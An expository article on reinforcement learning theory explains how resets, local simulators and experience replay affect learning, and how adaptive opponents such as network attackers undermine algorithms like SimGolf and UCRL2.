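# Reinforcement learning without resets or replay against opponents that adapt

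## The assumptions reinforcement learning makes about its environment

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error how to act. After each action it receives a numerical reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to increase later rewards. The method has been used to play board games and video games, to control robots and power systems and, more recently, to fine-tune large language models. Most of this work assumes that the program can start over after a failure, that it can encounter the same situation many times, and that its environment does not change its behaviour in response to the program's learning. All three assumptions fail when the program faces an attacker, a rival trader or a fraudster.

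### The basic model

The program that learns is the *learner*, and everything it acts on is its *environment*. At every step the environment is in some *state*, such as the position of a self-driving car or the condition of a patient. The learner picks an *action*, such as a turn of the wheel or a choice of drug, and gets a *reward*, a number that theorists usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The environment then moves to a new state. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each state. It may involve chance, like the policy of a goalkeeper who dives left six times out of ten.

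Rewards arrive one at a time, but the learner's aim is a large total. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define the *value* of a state under a policy as the total reward the learner can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. Where the interaction has no natural end the total could grow without limit, so theorists shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1:

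V(s) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting from state s.

With γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its weight after about 69 steps, and no total can exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. The other common method is to divide time into *episodes*, bounded rounds of interaction after which the environment returns to a starting state. Discounting is then unnecessary.

The Q-value of an action in a given state is the discounted total reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. A learner that knew the Q-values of the best policy could act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q-value in every state. These Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which each one equals the action's immediate reward plus γ times the expected highest Q-value at the next state. Many algorithms, including Q-learning, make small adjustments to a table or neural network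 of Q-value estimates until the equation holds.

The learner doesn't know at first where its actions lead, so it has to try things. A doctor who always prescribes the drug that has worked so far never finds out whether another works better, but one who keeps experimenting gives some patients the worse drug. Researchers call the first approach exploitation and the second exploration. If the learner can practise without its mistakes counting, the natural measure is sample complexity, the amount of experience it needs before its policy is nearly as good as the best one. If its mistakes count, the natural measure is *regret*, how much less reward it has collected than a better policy would have.

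Reinforcement learning usually takes place in a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. An MDP consists of states, actions, rewards and probabilities for the next state, and those probabilities depend only on the current state and action. In the standard discounted version, the probabilities also never change, so what the learner found out about a state earlier still holds. Chen and colleagues recall that, as a consequence, every such process has at least one policy that involves no randomness and is best from every state.

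An environment with a second decision-maker can be modeled as a *Markov game*, in which the next state and the rewards depend on the current state and the actions of all the players. The other player is called the *opponent* if its interests differ from the learner's. The learner's best policy then depends on what the opponent does, and a policy without randomness can be easy to exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always picks rock loses to one who always picks paper. Game theorists therefore look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Standard methods can compute one efficiently in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, but Chen and colleagues note that the computation is intractable in general when interests are more mixed. An equilibrium also describes how ideal players would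 behave, which doesn't predict what a particular fraudster will do.

If the opponent always plays the same policy, its moves are one more source of randomness in the environment, and the game reduces to an ordinary MDP. Much of what follows depends on how far real opponents depart from this case.

### Four levels of access to an environment

The difficulty of a learning problem depends partly on what the learner can do to the environment besides act in it. Theorists distinguish several levels of access. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, order these levels by strength, with one level stronger than another if a learner who has it can simulate the other.

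The most generous assumption is that the learner can sample any state at will. It names a state and an action, receives a reward and a sample of the next state, and can repeat this as often as it likes. A chess student does the same by setting up any position on the board and trying a move. This kind of access is called a generative model, a global simulator or random access. It removes the need to explore, since the learner never has to find its way to a state before testing it. But it is often unavailable, because the learner must already know which states exist in order to name one, as Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) explain in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*. For a robot arm, that means knowing which combinations of position and speed are physically possible, and for a video game, which images could be real frames.

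A *local simulator* lets the learner return to any state it has already visited and continue from there, like a save file in a video game. The learner doesn't need to know which other states exist, and a programmer can usually build a local simulator by saving the simulator's internal state. In *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin (2024) use this kind of access to prove guarantees that were out of reach in ordinary episodes. They also distinguish learners that need the simulator only in training from learners that need it every time they act. The Go program AlphaGo also used a simulator to search ahead during its matches. It could simulate the board because the rules of Go are public, but it could hardly simulate its human opponent.

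A weaker assumption is that the environment restarts at the beginning of each episode. The learner plays to the end, and the environment returns to its starting state or to a fresh random draw from the same set of starting states. The learner cannot return to the middle of an episode. Card games have this structure because the dealer shuffles and deals again after each hand, and most reinforcement learning experiments use it too. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) observe that researchers often split even naturally endless environments, such as Minecraft, into episodes for training. Their list of celebrated results that depend on episodes or equivalent assumptions includes DQN's Atari scores, AlphaGo, balloon navigation in the stratosphere, and DeepStack, a poker program that Bowling helped build.

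At the most restrictive level, the learner gets a single *unbroken run*, one stream of experience with no resets. A shop owner, for example, can raise prices in March and lower them in April, but April's customers have already seen March's prices. The learner may also fall into a *trap*, a state from which it can never recover. Theorists often exclude traps by assuming that the learner can get from any state to any other. Episodes guarantee this because they reset, but the assumption fails in an unbroken run if the shop can go bankrupt.

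Two other kinds of access fall outside this ladder. In one, the learner can start each episode from one of a wide range of states that the designer chose in advance. In the other, offline learning, the learner gets a fixed set of past records and cannot interact with the environment.

According to *NeoRL* (2024), resets stop an unstable system from diverging, keep exploration close to the states that matter for the task, and pull the learner out of bad regions. Resetting a simulation takes almost no effort, but with a physical robot somebody usually has to put things back by hand. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) criticizes common benchmarks for simply providing resets, as if from an oracle. *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* (2025) tested a widely used algorithm that favours policies with some randomness. Without resets of the robot's body, the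 learner could explore poorly and learn much more slowly or fail outright. Making the policy more random whenever performance stalled or fell recovered the lost performance, on simulated tasks and on a real robot. So at least part of the benefit of resets, in that setting, was exploration that the learner would otherwise have had to do itself.

None of these levels covers the opponent, which is a serious gap. In poker, the dealer resets the cards between hands, but the other players still remember earlier hands. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) models this situation. Every episode begins in the same state, but the opponent may choose its policy based on everything the learner has played in earlier episodes. A full *reset* also returns the opponent's memory to its starting state. This is possible in a simulated computer network with a scripted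 attacker, but not with a live attacker, even if the defender wipes and reinstalls every machine.

### Two meanings of replay

"Replay" has two meanings in this field. One is returning the environment to an earlier state, trying another action, and comparing the outcomes. This requires a reset or a simulator accurate enough to replace one.

The other is a training technique, which most papers call experience replay. The learner stores each step in a buffer (the state, action, reward, next state, and a flag for the end of an episode) and at every training step learns again from a random handful of these records. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that consecutive moments in a game look almost alike, and neural networks train poorly on long runs of near-identical samples. Random draws break up these runs and get more use out of each record. *Endpoint Replay* (2026), which shows how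 to shrink the buffer 50-fold with comparable results in one test environment, still ranks the technique among the most useful in the field. *Stored experience* is a less confusing name for it, and leaves *replay* for running the situation again. Yin and colleagues' software uses one buffer for what it needs to return the simulator to an earlier state, and a separate one for training records.

An agent that cannot reset its environment can still store experience, just as a shop can keep its sales records from March without being able to go back to March. But change makes those records less reliable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that old records may come from a policy very different from the current one. An opponent that reacts makes this worse, because a record of what happened after a lenient check in spring shows how the attacker responded to the defender's habits at that time. If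 those habits have since changed, the record may be wrong about how the attacker would respond today, even if it is accurate about the past.

Some researchers do without the buffer. In streaming reinforcement learning, the learner uses each step once and then discards it, which keeps the method small enough for modest hardware but means it needs far more experience. Nilaksh, Clavaud and colleagues (2026), in *Squeezing More from the Stream*, reduce that need by also training the learner to predict its own future internal representations. Their method runs on a few ordinary processor cores.

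### Kinds of opponent

Opponents differ in how much of the learner's past behaviour affects what they do next. A *fixed* opponent always plays the same policy, like a chess computer left on one setting. An *oblivious* opponent may change over time, but its changes don't depend on the learner. Examples include a competitor that sets its prices for the whole year in January and, for most purposes, the weather.

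An *adaptive* opponent responds to what the learner has done. If it reacts only to the learner's last *m* actions or policies, it is *memory-bounded*, like a neighbour who turns the music down for a week after every complaint and then forgets about it. An opponent with unlimited memory can hold a single early move against the learner indefinitely, as a lender might who never again deals with anyone who has defaulted. Defaulting is then a trap for the borrower, because nothing they do later will change the lender's response.

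*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) defines these classes exactly. The opponent fixes in advance one function per round, which takes the learner's whole sequence of actions so far and returns a loss. An oblivious opponent's functions depend only on the current action, while a memory-bounded opponent's can also depend on the previous *m* actions. One example of a memory of one round is the cost of switching actions, which depends only on the current action and the one before. Nguyen-Tang and Arora extend this to Markov games, with whole policies in place of single actions. They count the current policy as one of the *m*, whereas the 2012 paper counts only past actions. An opponent that reacts only as far back as the previous round therefore has a memory of one under the 2012 definition and two under theirs.

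Nguyen-Tang and Arora call an opponent stationary if its reaction rule never changes, so the same recent behaviour always draws the same response. The neighbour who always allows exactly one quiet week is stationary, unlike one who grows less patient with each complaint. A fixed opponent is both oblivious and stationary, and playing against one reduces to an MDP.

If a stationary opponent remembers only the learner's last *m* actions, the learner can in principle add those actions to the state and go back to treating the problem as an MDP. But as Arora and colleagues point out, the number of states multiplies with every round of memory. With two actions and a memory of 30 rounds, there are more than a billion possible histories.

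Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) note in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* that an early change of course can alter play far beyond *m* rounds, even when every player's strategy looks back only a few rounds. For example, a tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one slips once, the other retaliates, the first retaliates in turn, and they continue taking turns indefinitely, though neither remembers more than one round.

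Real opponents are often not oblivious. Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, gives the examples of human drivers who adjust to a self-driving car, traders who learn from an algorithm's trading patterns, and attackers who probe a network's defences and adapt. Nguyen-Tang and Arora add taxpayers who move house when a government changes its rates. Arora's paper also treats an intermediate case, in which the opponent's memory is unlimited but fades at a steady rate. This probably describes individual people fairly well, but it fits organisations less well, since a criminal group that keeps logs need not forget anything. The type of opponent also affects which measure of regret is suitable. External regret judges the learner against the opponent's actual moves, while policy regret allows for the moves the opponent would have made in response to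 a different policy.

Such parties are usually called *non-cooperative*, which can mislead because they need not be hostile. Most drivers, for example, mean a self-driving car no harm. In game theory, the term means that the players cannot make binding agreements. For a learner, it means in practice that the other party will not keep its behavior fixed, restart or reveal itself for the learner's benefit. This last condition deserves as much attention as the other two. In Arora's model, each side sees only its own partial signals of the state, and the opponent's observations and actions stay private, so the learner has to infer from its own results both how the environment works and how the opponent responds.

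### A defender and an attacker

A defender who screens incoming requests, such as payments or log-ins, might have to choose each day between a strict check and a lenient one. The attacker notices which check ran and plans the next day accordingly, so the defender's payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, depends on yesterday's check as well as today's.

| Yesterday's check | Payoff if today's check is strict | Payoff if today's check is lenient |
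|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Lenient | 0.2 | 0.3 |

This attacker remembers only one day and its reaction rule never changes, so it is about the mildest opponent that reacts at all. The defender does not know that the rule is fixed or how far back the attacker looks. It does not have the table, and each evening it sees only the payoff of the check it ran. With a local simulator that included the attacker, it could go back to Tuesday morning, when the attacker still remembered Monday's check, and try the other check. In an unbroken run, it can try only one check on any given Tuesday.

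Three questions about learners in this position need evidence. How much would the defender gain if it could return to an earlier day and choose again? How much worse does it do against an attacker that reacts than against one that doesn't? And what changes when the attacker gives up its simple rule and starts looking for a pattern in how the defender chooses its checks?

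## Theorems on what resets and simulators are worth

Going back a day helps the defender most when a mistake is permanent. It also helps when mistakes do little harm, because the defender can see several outcomes of the same action. Theorists have measured both effects for environments that follow fixed rules. For the defender, the rules are fixed if the attacker's way of reacting never changes and the reset restores the attacker's memory along with everything else.

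### One reset and a trap

Suppose the defender can also switch its check off. In a harmless world, nobody is planning an attack, and the defender earns 1 a day with the check off. In a hostile world, the first day without a check leads to a breach, and the defender earns 0 from that day on. A safe setting earns 0.6 a day in both worlds. The defender doesn't know which world it is in and can find out only by switching the check off.

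A defender that never tries "off" loses nothing in the hostile world but 0.4 a day in the harmless one. If it tries "off" on the first day, it loses nothing in the harmless world but 0.6 a day in the hostile one. If it randomizes and tries "off" with probability p, its expected loss is 0.4(1 − p) a day in the harmless world and 0.6p a day in the hostile one. These are equal at p = 0.4, where the expected loss is 0.24 a day. Any other p makes the loss larger in one of the worlds.

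Waiting to try "off" doesn't help the defender, because the two worlds look identical until it tries. It must therefore follow the same plan in both. Let x be the share of the T days that it expects to spend on the safe setting before trying "off". Its regret is then 0.4xT in the harmless world and 0.6(1 − x)T in the hostile one. The average of the two, with weights of 0.6 on the harmless world and 0.4 on the hostile one, is 0.24T whatever x is. Every algorithm therefore has a regret of at least 0.24T in at least one of the worlds, which is 240 over a thousand days.

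With a single reset, the defender can switch the check off on the first day and, if there is a breach, go back to that morning and keep the safe setting from then on. Even if the breached day counts, the defender's total loss is 0.6, however long the run lasts.

The reset has to undo everything, though, including any theft of data and the attacker's memory of the way in.

### Why one next state is not enough

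Even without traps, randomness makes it harder for a learner to judge how good each state is. Many algorithms choose among candidate Q-functions (complete sets of Q-values) by testing each one on the Bellman equation. The right-hand side of that equation averages over all possible next states, but the learner sees only one of them each time it acts.

Suppose a lenient check gives no reward today and leads, with equal probability, to a quiet day with reward 1 or a bad day with reward 0. The episode then ends, and there is no discounting. The correct values are 0.5 for today, 1 for the quiet day and 0 for the bad day. When the learner tests these values against a single observed next day, it compares 0.5 with either 1 or 0, so the squared error is 0.25 in both cases, although the true error is zero.

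This would not matter if it affected every candidate equally. The table compares the correct values with a wrong candidate whose values for the quiet day and the bad day are too close together. Each score is the sum of the average squared error for today and the average squared error for tomorrow.

| Candidate | Today | Quiet day | Bad day | Score with one next state | Score with two next states |
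|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

With one next state the wrong candidate scores better, and more episodes only make the learner surer of it. The reason is that squaring an error before averaging adds a variance:

average of (Q − r − γV(s′))² = (Q − r − γ × average of V(s′))² + γ² × variance of V(s′),

where Q is the candidate's value for today, r the reward and V(s′) its value for the next state. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, treats the same bias for a smoothed version of the Bellman equation. The learner can't simply subtract the variance, because it differs from one candidate to the next. Candidates that treat good and bad days as much the same have little of it, which is why the wrong one wins here.

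Drawing two independent next states from the same state solves the problem. The learner multiplies the errors from the two draws instead of squaring one error. For the correct values, the product is 0.25 when the two next states are the same and −0.25 when they differ. Each case occurs half the time, so the average is 0, as it should be. Researchers call the need for the second draw the double-sampling problem.

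In an environment with only a few states, an unbroken run supplies the extra draws of the next state because the learner keeps coming back to the same states. It rarely revisits a state when the state is a camera image or includes an attacker's long memory. Replaying stored experience doesn't help, since a stored transition always has the same next state. *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) makes the same point about logged data in general. It also covers a way to remove the bias without a second draw, but this requires solving a harder optimization problem in which one part of the algorithm minimizes what another part maximizes.

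*Borrowing From the Future* (Zhu and Ying, 2019) uses later steps of the same run to approximate the missing second sample of the next state. The method comes close to the unbiased one when next-state probabilities vary slowly from state to state. An attacker that switches tactics abruptly would probably violate that condition.

### SimGolf

A local simulator can sample as many next states as needed from the same state and action. Mhammedi and colleagues use this in their SimGolf algorithm, which starts with a set of candidate Q-functions and repeats the following steps.

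1. Among the candidates still in the set, it picks the one that promises the highest total reward from the start.
2. It plays one episode, always taking the action which that candidate rates highest.
3. It returns to each state it passed through, repeats the action it took there K times, and records K independent rewards and next states.
4. It averages these draws to estimate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for every candidate at once, and discards the candidates whose errors, summed over all episodes so far, exceed a threshold.

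The learner has played well if the optimistic candidate was right; otherwise the episode has probably led to states where the candidate's error shows, and the set of candidates shrinks. Averaging K draws divides the variance by K, so in the example above the correct values would score 0.0025 with K = 100 instead of 0.25. SimGolf sets K high enough that the remaining variance never pushes the correct candidate over the threshold. At the end it returns a random mixture of the policies it has played.

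The guarantee assumes *realizability*, meaning that the set contains the Q-function of the best policy, and *coverability*, which limits how many distinct places the environment has. A coverability of 20 means that, for some distribution over state-action pairs, no policy visits any pair more than 20 times as often as it would occur under that distribution. The learner doesn't need to know the distribution. Coverability can be small even with infinitely many states. In a *Block MDP*, a few hidden situations generate all the observations, as when a camera takes millions of different pictures of a robot that is always in one of ten positions. Coverability is then at most the number of hidden situations times the number of actions.

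Under these assumptions, SimGolf finds a policy within ε of the best after O(H⁵C² log(N)/ε⁴) episodes, where H is the episode length, C the coverability and N the number of candidates. Halving ε multiplies this bound by 16.

Earlier online methods, which can only play episodes from the start, needed stronger assumptions. GOLF, the algorithm that SimGolf adapts, searches its set for the function that best predicts the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, and subtracts that function's leftover error. For a perfect predictor, this error is exactly the unwanted variance. The method therefore requires *Bellman completeness*, meaning that the set contains a perfect predictor for the right-hand side of every candidate, including the wrong ones. This assumption is awkward because adding a candidate to the set can break it, though adding one never harms realizability. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement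 Learning* (2026) notes that completeness can rarely be verified in advance, and that without it errors build up from step to step until the algorithm settles on a poor policy. Online guarantees still rely on completeness. *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) builds on an earlier result that coverability and completeness together keep regret growing only with the square root of the number of episodes.

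The difference matters for some natural problems, such as *Exogenous Block MDPs*, where the observations also contain changes that the learner's actions never affect, like traffic passing behind a robot. Exogenous Block MDPs have low coverability but violate completeness. SimGolf was the first algorithm with a guarantee for their general form. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) gives a guarantee without resets, but under stronger conditions.

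SimGolf is mainly a proof that few episodes can be enough, because nobody knows how to search a large set efficiently for its most optimistic member. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore also give a more practical algorithm, RVFS. It keeps a list of states worth returning to, plays forward from each, and tests whether its value estimates hold at the states it reaches. When a test fails, RVFS adds that state to the list and refits the estimates. RVFS needs stronger assumptions than SimGolf, and its policy must query the simulator at every decision unless the learner starts with a suitable class of policies.

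### Is the simulator necessary?

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that realizability and coverability are not enough for a learner without a simulator. If so, these problems would be solvable only with resets. The conjecture appears to still be open, but several related results have been proved.

*An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (Wang, Wang and Kakade, 2021) studies problems where the best Q-function is a weighted sum of known features and the best action beats every other by a fixed margin. A learner that can sample any state at will solves these problems efficiently, but one that only plays episodes can need exponentially many samples. This proves a separation between ordinary episodes and unrestricted sampling, but the result doesn't compare episodes with a local simulator.

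Two results are strong evidence that resets also make some problems easier to compute, even when the number of samples is not the obstacle. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, asked which prediction problems a learner must be able to solve to explore a Block MDP. They found that predicting a number from one observation is enough with a local simulator, but that a learner with only episodes must be able to predict a number from a pair of observations, which helps it work out how one state leads to another. Earlier work had shown, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that prediction from single observations isn't always enough without resets.

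Records cannot always replace a simulator. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) proves that a learner that has only past records can need a number of records that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. This holds even with realizability and Bellman completeness, and even when the policy that made the records visited the best policy's states often enough. The proof uses a set of only four candidate functions.

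There has also been progress in the other direction. *Frozen Policy Iteration* (Ke, Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies problems where the Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of known features. Earlier methods for these problems either took impractical amounts of computation or needed a simulator. The paper's method avoids both when the next state is never random. The variance in the double-sampling problem is then zero, so one sample of the next state is enough. The result does not cover an attacker that randomizes.

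### Learning the best policy in a class

These guarantees all require candidate value functions. A designer may instead have only a set of policies, such as a few thousand rules for choosing between strict and lenient checks, and want to find the best one. Resets help much less in this case. Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved that the problem can require a number of samples exponential in the episode length even if the learner can sample any state, which also rules out a general sample-efficient solution with a local simulator. This holds even when coverability is only 2 and the set is closed under improvement, meaning that whenever a policy in the set could do better at some step, the set also contains a policy that makes the improvement.

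The proof uses a combination lock. At every step the learner chooses 0 or 1, and it earns a reward only if every choice matches a hidden code. Each state shows a new observation on every visit, so the learner can't tell whether its choices so far match the code. If states looked the same on every visit, it could work out the code one digit at a time. With 40 steps there are about a trillion possible codes. Sampling states at will doesn't help, because almost all observations come from states reached by a wrong choice.

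SimGolf is consistent with this because its bound depends on the logarithm of the size of the set of value functions, and a set that covered every such lock would be so large that even this logarithm would be exponential.

Starting episodes from a wide spread of states chosen by the designer works if the set of policies is closed under improvement. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that it can fail without that condition, even when episodes start in each state at least a sixth as often as any policy in the set reaches it. Their counterexample adds decoy states that no real episode reaches and reverses the final rewards there. Averaged over starts from real and decoy states, every sequence of actions earns a half, so the learner learns nothing about the code.

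A learner that could return to one particular observation would not be misled by the decoys, because it could try each final action there repeatedly and find out which one gives the reward. Krishnamurthy and colleagues combine the designer's spread of starting states with a local simulator, and call this *hybrid resets*. Their algorithm draws observations from the spread and works backwards from the last step, returning to each observation repeatedly to learn how it behaves. This produces a small table, called a policy emulator, that predicts the reward of every policy in the set. In Block MDPs, the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the number of hidden situations, the length of the episode and the logarithm of the number of policies. The set doesn't have to contain the best possible policy. The spread must satisfy a condition called pushforward concentrability, which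 means that each state's probability under the spread can't be too small compared with the probability of reaching that state in any single step. The two kinds of reset together are therefore enough for this problem, at least in Block MDPs, although neither is enough alone.

That left open whether the designer's spread is enough when the set does contain the best policy. Li (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets*, settled the question using OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Pro. The number of samples needed is still exponential in the episode length H if the spread merely covers the states that policies can reach, but exponential in √H under pushforward concentrability. The classical method learns one step at a time, working backward from the last, and its errors can multiply at every step. Li's version learns blocks of about √H steps by trying random actions within each block,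 so errors multiply only between blocks. This is an exponential improvement, but not enough for long tasks. With 100 steps, two actions and a concentrability of 2, the main factor in Li's bound is 4²⁰, or about a trillion.

These lower bounds describe worst cases. Most practical tasks give some feedback along the way, but an attacker has a strong incentive to withhold it.

### Starting positions in games

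In ordinary reinforcement learning, resetting more often mostly affects how fast an agent learns. In *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search*, Zhou, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2026) sent agents in simulated grid worlds back to the start at random moments. Moderate reset rates made the agents learn faster, and in a task with a cliff to avoid, they did not change the route the agents learned. An MDP has a policy that is best from every state, so that policy remains best wherever the agent starts.

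It can in a game with hidden information, because a player has to guess what the opponent is hiding, and the right guess depends on what the opponent usually does. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (Lanier, Monette and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a game in which the second player moves without seeing the first player's choice. The table gives the first player's payoff, and the second player's payoff is its negative.

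| | Second player picks A | Second player picks B |
|---|---|---|
| First player picks A | −1 | 1 |
| First player picks B | 1 | −10 |

At equilibrium, both players pick A with probability 11/13, the first player loses 9/13 on average, and the second player does equally well with A and B. Now suppose some training episodes start just after the first player's move, using records of players who chose A and B equally often. In those episodes the first player averages 0 against A and −4.5 against B, so the second player should pick B. Since the second player is indifferent at the real game's equilibrium, even a tiny share of these episodes makes B the better choice there, and the training game has a different equilibrium. A live first player who noticed the second player favoring B would pick A and win 1 every time the second player picked B.

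Lanier and colleagues still want to use recorded positions, because they save the learner from discovering long sequences of moves by itself. They trained self-play agents on small card games in which every choice required a walk across a grid with no time to spare. With 20-step walks, agents that always started from the beginning of the game learned nothing useful in Goofspiel, a bidding game. Agents kept improving when they started from positions in 1,000 recorded games, in which the choices were random but the walks were carried out competently.

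Lanier and colleagues correct the bias by telling both players whether an episode began normally or from a recorded position. Each policy then splits into two parts, one for each kind of start. They prove that in any equilibrium of this larger game, the parts for normal starts form an equilibrium of the original game. In practice the two parts share a neural network, so what the agent learns from recorded positions still helps it in normal play.

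In the game above, agents trained only on recorded starts remained easy to exploit. Training on an even mix of recorded and normal starts, with the label, mostly removed the bias, and the agents still explored well. In Goofspiel and a three-card version of poker, Lanier and colleagues saw little sign of bias even without normal starts, so the risk of bias depends on the game.

The same caution probably applies to a defender that trains in simulation from the middle of logged break-ins. The logs reflect how often past attackers chose each way in. Without normal starts and a label, the defender could learn to expect that same mixture, even though attackers are free to change it.

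## Algorithms with guarantees for one unbroken run

A learner in an unbroken run can't undo a mistake, but it can often return to an earlier state. Several algorithms have guarantees that rely on this. They assume an environment that follows fixed rules and doesn't respond strategically, such as a machine or a building, so any loss compared with a learner that has resets comes from the missing resets. An opponent that changes its rule breaks this assumption, and each algorithm then fails at a particular step.

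### The diameter

How long recovery takes depends on the environment. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure it by the *diameter*, D, which is the longest expected travel time from one state to another when each pair of states uses its fastest policy.

For the defender who chooses between a strict and a lenient check, the state is yesterday's check. The defender can get from either state to the other in one day, so the diameter is 1. Suppose attackers also share a list of easy targets. A lenient check can put the defender on the list, and a listed defender has a 1% chance of dropping off each day, whatever it does. Getting off the list takes 100 days on average, so the diameter is at least 100. If the chance is 0.1%, the diameter is at least 1,000. If it is zero, the defender can never leave the list and the diameter is infinite.

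A learner that doesn't know the rules has to try every action, and each try may strand it in a bad part of the environment for up to D steps on average. The resulting loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer, provided D is finite. If D is infinite, the loss can go on forever, as in the trap calculation, where every algorithm lost at least 0.24 a day in one of two possible worlds.

A finite diameter also makes the best long-run average reward, ρ*, the same from every starting state. Regret after T steps is then Tρ* minus the reward the learner has collected. For the defender, ρ* is 0.6, which it gets by running the strict check every day. Alternating between the checks would average 0.5, and running the lenient check every day would average 0.3.

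### UCRL2

Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, keeps two records for each action in each state: the average reward so far and how often each next state followed. It puts a margin of error around both. After N tries, the margin for the average reward is

√(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N),

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the current step and δ the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. A similar margin limits how far the true next-state probabilities can lie from the recorded frequencies. Every MDP that fits inside all the margins counts as plausible, and with high probability the real one is among them.

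These margins are wide. On day 1,000, with δ = 0.05, an action the defender has tried 100 times in a given state has a reward margin of 0.65 in either direction, on a scale of only 0 to 1. Halving the margin takes about four times as many tries.

UCRL2 then picks the plausible MDP in which the best policy would earn the most, and follows that policy. It finds both by improving a set of value estimates in rounds. Each round gives every action its highest plausible reward and shifts as much probability as the margins allow from the least valuable next states to the most valuable one. For example, if the estimated chance of reaching the most valuable state is 30%, and the probabilities may be off by 0.4 in total, the optimistic model uses 50%. Raising that chance by 0.2 means lowering the chances of other states by 0.2, which uses up the full 0.4.

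Optimism works here for the same reason as in SimGolf. If the policy earns less than the model predicted, the learner has been trying actions it knew little about, and trying them shrinks its margins for those actions.

The learner keeps the same policy for a whole phase. (Jaksch and colleagues call the phases episodes, although nothing returns to a starting state.) A phase ends when the learner has tried some action in some state as often during the phase as in all the time before it. The policy therefore changes rarely. With two states and two actions, a million steps contain at most 83 phases. Rare changes matter in an unbroken run because a new policy may need up to D steps to reach the part of the environment where it earns high rewards, and a learner that switched constantly could spend the whole run moving between such parts.

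The diameter also limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If the learner ends up in a worse state than its model predicted, it can travel to the better one in D steps on average and miss at most 1 per step, so the surprise costs it at most D. Adding up these costs, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the regret after T steps is at most

34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

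The average loss per step therefore shrinks to zero, which no algorithm can guarantee when there are traps. But the bound is very loose for short runs. Even for the defender, with two states, two actions and a diameter of 1, it exceeds the number of days until about day 137,000, so it guarantees nothing for the first 375 years. UCRL2 may do much better in practice.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm there is an environment in which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT), provided that there are at least ten states and ten actions, the diameter is large enough and the run is long enough. The environment they construct has many pairs of states, each with one state of reward 0 and one of reward 1. The learner moves between the two states of a pair with probability 4/D per step whichever action it takes, except that one action in one pair reaches the state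 with reward 1 slightly more often. Because these moves are rare, the learner needs many steps to detect the better action.

UCRL2 may never settle on the best policy when some states are unreachable, because it assigns each unvisited state the highest possible reward and a small chance of being reached. Treating unseen transitions as impossible and doing some exploration between phases solves this but adds a large constant to the regret.

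If the environment's rules change a few times, the learner can periodically discard its records and restart UCRL2. With ℓ periods of constant rules in T steps, it should restart about every (T/ℓ)^(2/3) steps. For eight periods in 1,000 daily steps, that is every 25 days. Regret against the best policy of each period then grows with ℓ^(1/3)T^(2/3) instead of √T.

An opponent that changes its rule invalidates the confidence sets, because the records mix results from the old and new rules. Suppose a lenient check after a strict one has earned a reward of 0.8 on each of 300 days, then the attacker changes its behaviour and the reward drops to 0.1. After 100 more days the recorded average is still 0.625, above the 0.6 from staying strict. Restarts help only if changes are rare. If the attacker changes its rule whenever the defender has settled, ℓ grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret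 bound. Jaksch and colleagues note that an opponent who sets the rewards in response to the learner's history can inflict a loss that grows linearly with time.

### How far the gap has closed

The upper bound for UCRL2 is larger than the lower bound by a factor of about √(DS), apart from constants and logarithms. Jaksch and colleagues correctly conjectured that the lower bound had the right dependence on D and S. Later algorithms match it up to logarithmic factors, and most of them replace the diameter with the *span*, the largest difference in total reward that the starting state can make under the best policy. The span never exceeds the diameter. For the defender it is 0.4, because a day that follows a lenient check has a reward of 0.2 instead of 0.6 and later rewards are the same.

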